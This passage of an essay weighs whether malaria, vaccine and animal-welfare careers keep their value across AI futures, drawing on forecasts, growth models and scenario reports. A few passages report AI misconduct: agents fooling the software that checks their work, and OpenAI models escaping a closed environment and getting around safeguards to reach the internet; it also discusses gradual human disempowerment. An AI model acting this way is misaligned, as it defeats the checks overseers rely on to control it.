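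But growth would greatly reduce the generosity needed. If the American economy grew tenfold and aid stayed at 0.24% of income, aid would be about $550 billion a year, roughly 25 times what HIV programmes need. A single willing government, or perhaps a single billionaire, could then pay for those programmes. Wealth on that scale might not guarantee that anyone ends HIV or malaria, but many more people would be able to choose to do so.

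Besides, if clinics stay closed for decades after superintelligence, the outcome isn't very good, however well the AI systems behave. Obstacles to delivery therefore can't disprove premise 2. They are a reason to think that a very good outcome is less likely and a muddled future more likely, or to expect AI's benefits to reach the poor later, which would give earlier work more years to do good.

### Factory farming

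Clatterbuck and arvomm think factory farming will be harder for AI to end than malaria. Cheap meat grown from cells might put factory farms out of business, but shoppers have been slow to accept meat substitutes, and meat companies will use AI to defend their position. An AI system aligned with what most people now want might even make factory farms more efficient and much larger. In the discussion under ScienceMon's post, Caleb Maresca also argued that AI could go well for humans without going well for animals.

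The two also argued that it would take years to build enough factories for cultured meat. A commenter disagreed, arguing that AI could go straight to an efficient production process, without years of gradual improvement, and could design faster ways to build the factories. Investors would have far more money, partly from AI-driven growth, and would hesitate less once a design was shown to work. Companies could then build many factories at once, and might meet all the likely demand within a couple of years. The commenter called this speculative, but one of the essay's authors conceded that production capacity was a weak part of their case.

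They still disagreed about demand. The author expected richer shoppers to buy meat from better-treated animals but was less confident that they would accept cultured meat, and thought social and legal resistance might keep companies from building plants to produce it. The author also acknowledged that habits might change quickly if substitutes became far cheaper than meat. An advocate who expects this could concentrate on keeping substitutes legal, which AI would have trouble doing for her.

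### Living to see the good outcome

A very good outcome might make some earlier work more valuable, because a child saved by a bed net now could live to enjoy it. We can estimate how much this could matter from figures Bostrom uses to study a different question, how soon to launch superintelligence. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level forever, average life expectancy would be 1 / 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. He assumes the average person alive today has about 40 years left without superintelligence.

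It takes only simple reasoning to apply this to malaria. Suppose a two-year-old who survives would otherwise live another 60 years, and let q be the chance that such medicine arrives in time and reaches her. Leaving catastrophe aside,

expected years gained = (1 − q) × 60 + q × 1,400

Saving her life gains 194 expected years at q = 10%, more than three times the usual figure, and 462 at q = 30%. The opposite of Premise 2 is then true for life-saving work, which does the most good in the very good outcome. The patient's age would also matter less than usual. Keeping an 80-year-old alive for five more years could be worth as much as saving a child, if the new medicine arrived at the end of those five years.

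One weakness is that q may be small for the people malaria programmes serve. Lenacapavir's slow spread gives some idea of how long a child in rural Malawi might wait for rejuvenation. Rejuvenation might also add only 20 years of life, a case Bostrom considers, and the survivor's gain would then be useful but ordinary.

The long life also counts for much less to someone who discounts the future. At 3% a year, one of the rates Bostrom considers, 60 years of life have a present value of about 28 years, and a life with a 0.07% yearly risk of death has a present value of about 33, which is less than a fifth more. Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting because it treats a person's happiness as less important only because it comes later, but the argument has little force for those who accept it.

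Another objection is ethical. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live may see little special value in helping one more person survive into a rich future. That society could create new people, so the number of good lives in it might depend on its resources and choices, not on who survived malaria in 2030.

Even if the argument succeeds, it also makes AI work more valuable. Raising the chance of a very good outcome by one in a hundred million, for eight billion people who each stand to gain 1,360 years, is worth about 109,000 expected years. At 462 years a child, the malaria job would have to save about 235 children to match that, which would cost roughly $700,000 at the $3,000 a life that Todd cites. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the comparison depends on whether the graduate has any good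 reason to think her AI work would produce one. For a person like ScienceMon, who claims neither the technical skill nor the policy conviction to work on AI safety, the malaria nets may well do more good.

### Shaping the good outcome

In reply to ScienceMon, Jackson Wagner argued that even among futures without a catastrophe, the best would be far better than the median. AI might cure every human disease and still leave a few company heads to decide what kind of society everyone lives in. Its benefits might also not extend to animals. If work done now on democracy or the treatment of animals affects which of these futures comes about, its effects could last as long as the future does.

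Health work might have some of this influence. Wagner suggests reforming clinical trials so that AI-driven treatments arrive sooner, and lobbying for poor countries to get quick access to them. Patients would benefit directly, and the precedent might affect how societies share later advances. Clatterbuck and arvomm make a related case for animal advocacy, which could change the values of the people who control AI and the material they train it on.

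However, institutions built now may not last until they are needed. The United States founded USAID in 1961 and made it the largest aid agency in the world. In January 2025 an executive order suspended most American foreign aid, and by 10 March the government had announced that it would cancel 83% of USAID's programmes. If an agency of that size could lose most of its work in two months, a new access programme may not survive twenty years of politics and then the arrival of transformative AI. Changes in public values may last longer, though they are harder to bring about and measure.

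AI might also make this work redundant by doing the moral thinking itself. Tristan Cook, another participant in the discussion, mentioned a superintelligence that acts on "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. If it worked as intended, it might protect animals whether or not anyone had campaigned for them. But the result would still depend on its starting point. If its designers consult only human wishes, and most people decide on reflection to keep factory farms, campaigning for animals will have mattered a great deal.

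It is also hard to tell whether an effort made today will improve the distant future. Clatterbuck and arvomm raise this problem for AI work, where an action may make one future only slightly more likely than another, and nobody may know which is better. The same doubt applies to an animal advocate who hopes to influence superintelligence, but she can justify much of her work by the hens that will suffer less next year. The graduate can also justify her nets by their near-term benefits, but distributing them is unlikely to have much influence on who governs a world with superintelligence or how that world treats animals.

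## What futures lie between catastrophe and a very good outcome?

The dilemma considers only futures in which AI ruins the world or fixes it. In 1951, Bertrand Russell forecast three possible futures and left out the one that happened, in which rival states kept their nuclear weapons and people went on dying of malaria. His failed forecast shows that a list of extreme outcomes can look complete when it isn't, though it doesn't show that AI's effects will be moderate.

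AI could lead to a future between catastrophe and a very good outcome in at least five ways. Technical progress may stall, AI may improve but spread slowly, or companies and governments may hold it back. Any of these would give the graduate a slow or non-transformative future. The future would be muddled, at least at first, if AI became powerful soon but either a few people kept most of the gains or people in general lost influence over their societies.

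### Progress stalls

In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak describe a future in which improving AI takes so much more data and computing power that it becomes too expensive to use in many fields. People would remain more reliable than AI at most jobs and would use less energy. AI would still take over some work and raise productivity, but it would change society much less than people now expect. Aaronson and Barak compare this with nuclear power, which has delivered little of what people first hoped for. They don't say how likely this future is.

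*Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, has a similar scenario called Plateau, in which developers run short of new data and AI agents learn to fool the software that checks their work instead of learning the task. CFG placed these problems in 2026, which now looks too early, though a stall could still come later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

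Even if AI progress stalled, people would go on finding uses for the AI they had. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, includes a stall as one of its four scenarios. According to a summary in The Northlines, AI in that scenario can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but it makes things up and depends on people for detailed instructions, context and review. A health ministry could spend twenty years learning to use AI of that quality well.

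### AI spreads slowly

AI might keep improving and still take decades to change most people's lives. Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, which separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, gives an example from law: building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan sees limits to speed at every stage. He compares this to the electrification of factories, which brought its full benefits only after owners had reorganised the buildings and the work.

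Suppose that by 2030 a language model can plan bed net distribution better than any human manager. A health ministry still has to get a working product, collect usable records from its districts, train its staff and change its purchasing rules. If each step takes three years and can't start until the previous one is finished, the ministry gets the full benefit in 2042.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the two, accepts that effects may come gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The factory comparison has a weakness here, because electric motors couldn't redesign the factory. An AI system could write the ministry's software, clean up its records and train its staff, which might shorten the twelve years to three.

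Even so, different places would change at different speeds. In the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), commercial and security pressures drive fast adoption in most scenarios, but barriers make adoption uneven in every scenario. Most malaria work happens in rural clinics with poor records and little money, which are likely to be among the last to change.

### Companies or governments hold AI back

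In 2026 some companies slowed their own work. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). On 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). OpenAI paused again that month when an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

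On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would begin the first stage of training its next model in January instead of November, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with progress on safety. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also won't use it for research on making later models more capable. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, which developers could raise as confidence in safety measures grew. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

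These steps aren't yet enough to create a slow future. A six-week delay is about 0.4% of a thirty-year career. Amodei calls the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but a few months hardly affect a malaria programme. He also rejects a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

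His proposals for legislation could matter more. He wants to block the training or release of models above set capability levels until safety and security have improved to match. Such a rule has no fixed end date, so the delay could last years if safety research went badly. But the political obstacles are large. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted in August that there was no formal agreement to slow down. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI's November proposal leaves open who would enforce its limits and what governments would do.

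A deliberate delay is also less dependable than one that exists because developers don't know how to build more capable AI. If they do know how, one government or company could end the delay within months by breaking the agreement. Someone whose work will take thirty years to produce results would need the agreement to survive many changes of leadership.

### A few people keep most of the gains

AI could become very powerful and still leave most people little better off. The UK Government Office for Science expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI towards 2030. A large share of the gains would then go to those companies, their investors and whoever controls the main inputs. In one of its scenarios, Transformation Economy, AI matches most people at most mental tasks, many workers lose their jobs, and most of the profits leave Britain. Malawi has more reason to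 worry about this than Britain does, because its government can't easily tax a company in California and has less money to help people whose work disappears.

AI might still be cheap. The Government Office for Science also expects many abilities below the frontier to become widely available. A clinic in Malawi might therefore have a free system that diagnoses malaria very well but no money for the drugs.

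Aaronson and Barak describe a harsher version in which AI enriches "a tiny elite", puts huge numbers of people out of work and greatly expands surveillance. In this version, AI also removes an old defence against oppression, because rulers no longer depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

In this future, whether malaria persists would depend on whether a small group chose to pay to control it. A graduate who could influence that choice might do more good than one who distributed bed nets.

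### People gradually lose influence

Humanity might lose control without any AI system seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People steer them openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also depend on human labour, so they can't neglect people too badly for long. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century. Consumer spending is around 70% of output, and people can spend that much mainly because their work is worth paying for.

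If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. As wages fall, people's spending has less influence on what gets produced. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect their position politically.

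Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich through investments or government payments, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Disempowerment could become permanent and end in human extinction, so such a future might be muddled for decades and then become a catastrophe.

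*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanism in this account and in a similar one by Kasirzadeh, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalled or governments held AI back, people might lose only some of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues also assume that governments don't redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. Such redistribution would keep people fed but leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed their work.

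### Other ways to divide the middle

Aaronson and Barak sort futures into five worlds by asking, in turn, whether AI progress stalls, whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form, and whether the result is good or bad. Three of the worlds lie between the extremes. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls. In Futurama, AI has effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution but remains a tool, and it reduces poverty and brings healthcare to more people. AI-Dystopia has much the same technology, but with the harmful results described above. The two extremes are Singularia, where benevolent AIs provide unlimited abundance, and Paperclipalypse, where AIs kill everyone. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Futurama and AI-Dystopia a combined probability of more than half (*Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?*, 2024).

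In "Five Worlds of AI", by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, a stall in AI progress is called AI-Fizzle. They also wonder whether politics could make AI fizzle, which would cover a deliberate slowdown. If AI spreads slowly and does good, that is Futurama arriving late. If a few people keep the gains, it is AI-Dystopia. Gradual disempowerment fits none of the worlds well because it could look like Futurama while the economy grows and end like Paperclipalypse.

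A commenter on *Five worlds of AI* by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak objected that picking examples far from one another makes the categories look more separate than they are. The objection also applies to the five futures here, since AI could spread slowly in Malawi while a few companies in California grow enormously rich. Aaronson and Barak allow for mixtures of worlds and shifts between them, and they add that some people might call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia.

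*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* sets out scenarios that differ mainly in whether technical progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The Government Office for Science's scenarios also differ in how widely people use AI, who controls it, how secure it is, what happens to jobs and how far countries cooperate. Progress slows in two of them, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but only Open Frontier has widespread use and considerable job losses. Separating progress from use helps the graduate, whose work depends on what reaches the clinics. But both sets of scenarios stop at 2030, when she would be four years into her career.

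### Will there still be a problem, and a job?

To find out whether her work would matter in a given future, the graduate can ask:

1. Does the problem persist?
2. Can anyone still reduce it?
3. Does reducing it still take human labour?

Her work does much good in that future only if all three answers are yes. Any good she does before that future arrives counts separately.

Malaria would persist for years if AI stalled, spread slowly or was deliberately delayed, because the means to end it quickly wouldn't have arrived. If a few people kept the gains from AI, malaria would persist wherever they declined to pay to end it. Under gradual disempowerment, people might stay rich enough to get rid of malaria while losing influence over everything else, or they might become too poor to buy nets.

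A problem can also persist when nobody can reduce it. In most of these futures, more nets would still protect more children. But in the later stages of absolute disempowerment, a malaria programme might be unable to get fuel, money or permission to operate, however many people wanted to help.

The third question is the easiest to overlook. Suppose malaria would kill 1,000 people a year in a district without a control programme. A good manager would prevent 100 of those deaths, and an AI system in the same job would prevent 95. If the manager costs $60,000 a year and the AI system costs $5,000, choosing the AI system saves $55,000, enough to save about 18 more people at the $3,000 a life that Todd cites. The programme would then prevent about 113 deaths without the manager, compared with 100 with her. Almost 900 people would still die each year, so the district would still need money, but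 it would not need her as its manager. Someone who earned or raised that money elsewhere could still do a great deal of good.

The example assumes that AI can do the whole job, which would end the manager's career. Perhaps AI can plan deliveries but can't persuade a suspicious village to accept the nets. The programme would still need a manager, and with AI doing the planning, she might run three districts instead of one. If she did equally well in each, she would prevent 300 deaths a year, so partial automation can make a career like hers more valuable.

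The table applies the three questions to a malaria programme manager, a vaccine researcher and someone who campaigns for laws to protect farm animals. The entries are judgements about typical cases. "Yes" means all three answers are yes.

| Future | Malaria programme manager | Vaccine researcher | Campaigner for legal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Yes. Malaria continues, and AI needs people to check its work and deal with communities. | Yes. AI speeds up her research but can't complete it alone. | Yes. People still make the laws, much as they do now. |
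| AI spreads slowly | Yes, perhaps for decades. Rural health services are likely to adopt AI late. | Yes at first, then less. Rich laboratories adopt AI early, although trials still take time. | Yes. Voters and legislators still decide, though AI helps both sides. |
| Companies or governments hold AI back | Yes, while the delay lasts. Systems that could replace her arrive later. | Yes, while it lasts. AI takes longer to overtake her. | Yes. She has longer to change the law before AI becomes powerful. |
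| A few people keep the gains | Partly. Malaria persists where nobody pays, but AI may do much of her job. | Mostly no. AI can do the research if its owners choose to fund it. | Partly. Animals still need protection, but her opponents may have far more money and better AI. |
| People lose influence | Yes early on, then no. People eventually can't command the money or supplies. | Mostly no. AI takes over research well before people lose all influence. | Yes early on, then no. Laws passed in time might last, but public pressure stops working. |

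The third question matters most for the researcher, because AI systems will probably be able to do her work before they can run a rural health programme. A slowdown would therefore help her in particular. In the earlier example, she brings a vaccine forward from 2036 to 2034. If AI would have supplied it in 2035, her work makes it available only one year sooner, but if a slowdown moves that date to 2037, her work makes it available two years sooner.

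AI may write the campaigner's speeches and legal briefs, but as long as people make the laws, somebody has to persuade them, and they may trust a person more than a machine. Her work is likely to fail on the second question instead, if governments stop responding to public pressure. She may therefore have less time than the many yeses in the table suggest.

### Should people save their resources and wait?

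In a muddled future, today's plans may become obsolete. A cheap new drug, a change of government or the collapse of a health ministry could ruin a ten-year malaria plan. Perhaps the graduate and her donors should save their resources until the largest changes are over. Clatterbuck and arvomm include this argument for waiting among their three versions of the argument against work outside AI, and they have several replies to it.

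They observe that some facts will last. AI may change the poultry industry, and with it the best way to campaign, but it probably won't change whether chickens are sentient or what makes them suffer, though they admit that AI might help someone engineer chickens that suffer less. They also expect human psychology and moral philosophy to remain important during the transition. This is a good argument for research into lasting facts, but a weaker one for delivery plans, because the best response to a problem usually changes faster than the problem does. For example, knowing how mosquitoes spread malaria will stay useful for longer than knowing which supplier sells the cheapest nets.

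They also reply that a field loses people and money when it stops work, so nobody may be left to help once AI has changed the world. I think this is their strongest point, especially about careers. The graduate can't save a year of her work for later the way a donor can keep $100,000 in the bank for ten years. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related effect. When people expect AI to take over a task, they invest less in learning to do it, which makes the takeover more likely. Still, keeping expertise alive is worthwhile only if the work will need human experts later.

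Clatterbuck and arvomm also suggest that AI's unknown effects can cancel out. If AI is as likely to help a plan as to hinder it, the present plan may remain the best bet. This is right for a choice that has to be made now, but it ignores what a donor could learn by waiting. Suppose project A does 200 units of good if AI develops one way and none if it develops the other, project B does the reverse, and the two ways are equally likely. A donor who chooses today can expect 100 units from either project. A donor who waits to see how AI develops can choose the right project and get 200 units, minus whatever the delay loses. Waiting is better if the delay loses less than half the value.

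Bed nets are different because their benefits come within about three years, however AI develops. A donor who waited would learn little that affects the choice, and children would die in the meantime.

The two also reply that plans for AI work face the same uncertainty. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later piece by Narayanan and Kapoor, supports this. It reports that AI companions and the harm flattering chatbots can do to users' mental health took most observers by surprise, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections hasn't materialised. An AI safety plan can therefore become obsolete as easily as a malaria plan, so the risk of obsolescence alone is no reason to move from malaria to AI.

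But the comparison doesn't show that either plan is good. A defender of AI work can add that some of it has a deadline, since nobody can prevent a catastrophe after it has happened. Most malaria research could resume later, though the delay would do harm. This is a reason to do urgent AI work despite the uncertainty, and it weakens the fourth reply, but it doesn't restore the case for not working on malaria.

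Anyone who waits also needs to know when to stop waiting. If AI spreads over forty years, a person who waits for the changes to finish will spend her whole career waiting, even though malaria work keeps most of its value in that kind of future. If progress stalls, the great change she is waiting for may never come. A research centre with a thirty-year plan may do better to commit money five years at a time, so that researchers can keep their skills and donors can change course when they have seen what AI does.

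## How likely are the slow, muddled and non-transformative futures?

Premise 4 of the dilemma, that these futures are improbable, combines a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive with a forecast of what it will change. Someone may expect AI to outperform every human expert by 2030 and still expect malaria to exist in 2060, because health services change slowly. Someone else may think transformative AI would end malaria within five years of arriving but doubt that it will arrive before 2070. Both have reason to think the graduate's malaria job will stay useful for a long time.

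### When powerful AI might arrive

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that when well-informed people keep disagreeing about timelines, nobody should be confident in a narrow range of years. His 2026 forecast is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from about 2029 to 2126, which leaves a 10% chance that such AI takes more than a century to arrive.

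Ord also reproduces a forecast by Kokotajlo, one of the best-known believers in short timelines, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 90th percentile is after 2050. Ord divides the same forecast by American presidential terms, which gives 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, and 13% for the one after. That still leaves 24% for dates after January 2037.

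The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI to take longer. In April and May 2026, the institute asked how likely it is that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To qualify as AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the chance of such agreement at 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

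Multiplying the two answers gives the chance of AGI by 2050:

80% × 50% = 40%

That leaves about a 60% chance of no AGI by 2050, including a 20% chance of none before 2100. This reading is rough because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, more than 10% after 2050 |
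| Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned, and doubles the rate of technological progress | Median 2038, 10% after about 2126 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | About 40% by 2050, 20% not before 2100 |

The first and last rows differ widely. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a wait beyond 2050 at a little over 10%, while the panel's answers imply about 60%. Their different definitions can explain only some of this gap. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, affordable and good at every desk job, which could delay it, but Kokotajlo's AI has to match the top experts, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile, as the panel requires.

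The wording of a question can greatly change the forecast. A November 2025 post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, notes that researchers surveyed by the group AI Impacts gave a median date 69 years later when asked about automating "occupations" instead of "tasks". A graduate who takes a single year from a headline may not know which of the two it refers to.

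### How quickly the forecasts move

Ord points to a graph in which the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about fifty years away to about five within five years. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has changed its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. An automated coder is AI so good that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

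In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little further change in August. Halstead thought the AI Futures Project's own model looked too confident, so he lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

The group changed its forecasts sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At about that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

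Their main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's AI is improving about twice as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large from AI by November. They then tried several simple extrapolations, most of which had the superhuman researcher arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

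These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so the group's numbers need adjusting if governments or companies may hold AI back. For example, a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the automation of white-collar work past 2027 would lower the group's 35 to 65% to about 25 to 45%.

The graduate also learns less from the November update about distant dates than about the next two years. A forecaster can move a median forward by a year and barely change the chance of a wait beyond 2050, and that chance matters more than the median to someone planning thirty years of work.

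### What very capable AI might change

The most detailed forecasts of AI's effects come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) ran between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it, and the economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region to adjust for these differences.

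Respondents considered scenarios much like the slow and rapid ones behind the catastrophe forecasts, with a moderate one in between. By the end of 2030:

- With *slow* progress, AI writes literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student and can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- With *moderate* progress, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
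- With *rapid* progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

In each scenario, AI can do these things as cheaply and reliably as people can, though it may not be widely adopted. "Slow" here describes what AI can do by 2030, so it differs from the slow future in the graduate's list.

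Economists on average gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%, for a total of 61.4% on moderate or rapid progress. Superforecasters expected slightly slower progress, giving 45.0% to slow and 12.6% to rapid. The public gave rapid progress an 18.1% chance, the highest of any group.

Respondents then forecast the American economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario in turn. These are the economists' median forecasts:

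| United States | Recent level | 2050, everything considered | 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71% | 75% | 80% |
| Share of output paid to workers | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
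| Average life satisfaction, out of 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

The last column describes a future much like the muddled one. AI can do most human work by 2030, and twenty years later the typical American household is richer, wealth is more concentrated, fewer people work, and people are no more satisfied with their lives. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly ten million lost jobs to AI in this case. Other groups expected faster growth in the rapid scenario, with medians of 4.0% for superforecasters, 4.5% for the public and 5.3% for the AI specialists, but none expected the roughly 30% a year that some writers discuss.

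Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by slow diffusion, as Narayanan and Kapoor would, and cited electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, climate change, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. By 2050, the American economy would be about 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in the economists' main forecast. But even at 3.5% a year, it would still take 67 years to reach the tenfold growth that would let rich countries pay for HIV and malaria programmes with little strain.

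So someone can agree with the AI companies about what AI will soon be able to do and still expect large problems to remain for most of the graduate's career. Premise 4 holds only if AI progresses rapidly and that progress also transforms the world quickly.

Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree more about AI's economic effects than about how capable it will become. Two economists may forecast different growth because one gives rapid progress a 30% chance and the other gives it 5%, or because they agree on those chances but expect different growth if rapid progress happens. For growth in 2030, disagreement about AI's effects accounted for 16.1% of the total variance in the forecasts, and disagreement about its capabilities accounted for 0.3%. For labour participation in 2050, the figures were 39.7% and 0.2%. Most of the remaining variance came from each economist's own uncertainty.

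These figures probably overstate the difference. The calculation combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario, so it counts disagreement over which of the two will happen as disagreement about their effects. People may also have imagined different AI systems when they read "rapid". Karger and colleagues acknowledge this second problem but think it had little influence, because people made broadly similar assumptions in their written explanations. Cunningham, an economist they argue against, thinks forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about the AI.

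The forecasts also cover only the United States. American growth is a poor guide to when a Malawian clinic will get better drugs. Karger and colleagues cite work by Korinek and Stiglitz, who argue that AI concentrates profits in the richest economies and makes it harder for poorer countries to grow quickly in the ways they did in the twentieth century. If they are right, the people served by malaria programmes are more likely to see a muddled future than the American forecasts imply.

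### The case for explosive growth

Some economists think highly capable AI could make growth much faster than anything in the table. Karger and colleagues summarise a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023) of models in which AI automates both production and research and growth keeps accelerating.

At present, a company that doubles its machines without doubling its workforce gets less than twice the output, because there aren't enough people to run the machines. Adding machines therefore brings smaller and smaller gains. If AI can do all the workers' jobs, the company can buy more labour as easily as it buys more machines, and doubling both doubles its output. The economy can then keep growing just by investing part of what it produces:

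growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − share of capital that wears out

"Capital" now includes the AI systems. Suppose people invest 25% of output, each dollar of capital produces $0.40 a year, and 5% of capital wears out each year. The economy grows at 0.25 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 5% a year. If AI researchers then double what each dollar of capital produces, growth rises to 15%. A larger economy can pay for more AI researchers, who raise productivity again, so the growth rate keeps rising.

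Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) estimate that if people develop AI that can broadly replace human labour, there is about a 50% chance of explosive economic growth by 2100, meaning growth far above recent historical rates. They accept that regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of aligning AI could each prevent it.

The difference matters a lot to the graduate. An economy growing 30% a year is ten times larger after about nine years, so a muddled future could become a very good one before she turns forty.

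The usual objection to explosive growth is that a few tasks may stay slow and hold back everything else. Suppose AI does all the work of a malaria programme for free except visiting villages, which takes a fifth of the staff's time. The programme can move all its staff to visits and reach five times as many villages, but after that, improving the AI won't help it reach more. Growth explodes only if AI and robots can do nearly everything, or if people stop needing the rest. Acemoglu, a sceptic, estimates that realistic use of AI in the near term would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because many of the tasks AI can do are low in value or it can't yet do them reliably.

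The economists' forecast of 3.5% growth still looks low for a scenario in which AI and robots match people's cost and reliability at most tasks by 2030. Shortages and slow adoption would have to hold growth down for another twenty years while AI presumably kept improving. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too much on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. The median economist gave a 10% chance of growth above 7% by 2050 under rapid progress, though 7% is still well below explosive growth.

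Explosive growth wouldn't guarantee a very good outcome either. Korinek has modelled an economy after AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year and wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

### How far to trust the forecasts

The three-scenario question has drawn criticism since the Forecasting Research Institute put it to its regular expert panel in 2025. *A major flaw*, the post that recalled the AI Impacts survey, quotes the slow scenario in full. Besides the abilities and household robots already mentioned, AI in this scenario can book a family's holiday and make a three-minute song as good as one from a major record label. The post describes this as close to AGI and objects that respondents could not choose a future in which AI hardly improves. Calling so much progress "slow" may also have led respondents to expect more.

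One of the institute's researchers replied that the question asks for the best match, so the slow scenario also covers anything slower. The researcher added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the level described in the slow scenario. Part of that scenario now looks less demanding. By May 2026, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a person about three hours, with an 80% success rate. The scenario's household robots seem further off, since forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect similar ones until mid-2032.

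The critic is right that the question can't show how likely a complete stall is. Neither can the economists' 38.6% for slow progress, because Karger and colleagues use much the same scenarios. That figure covers both a complete stall and AI that does half of all day-long freelance software jobs.

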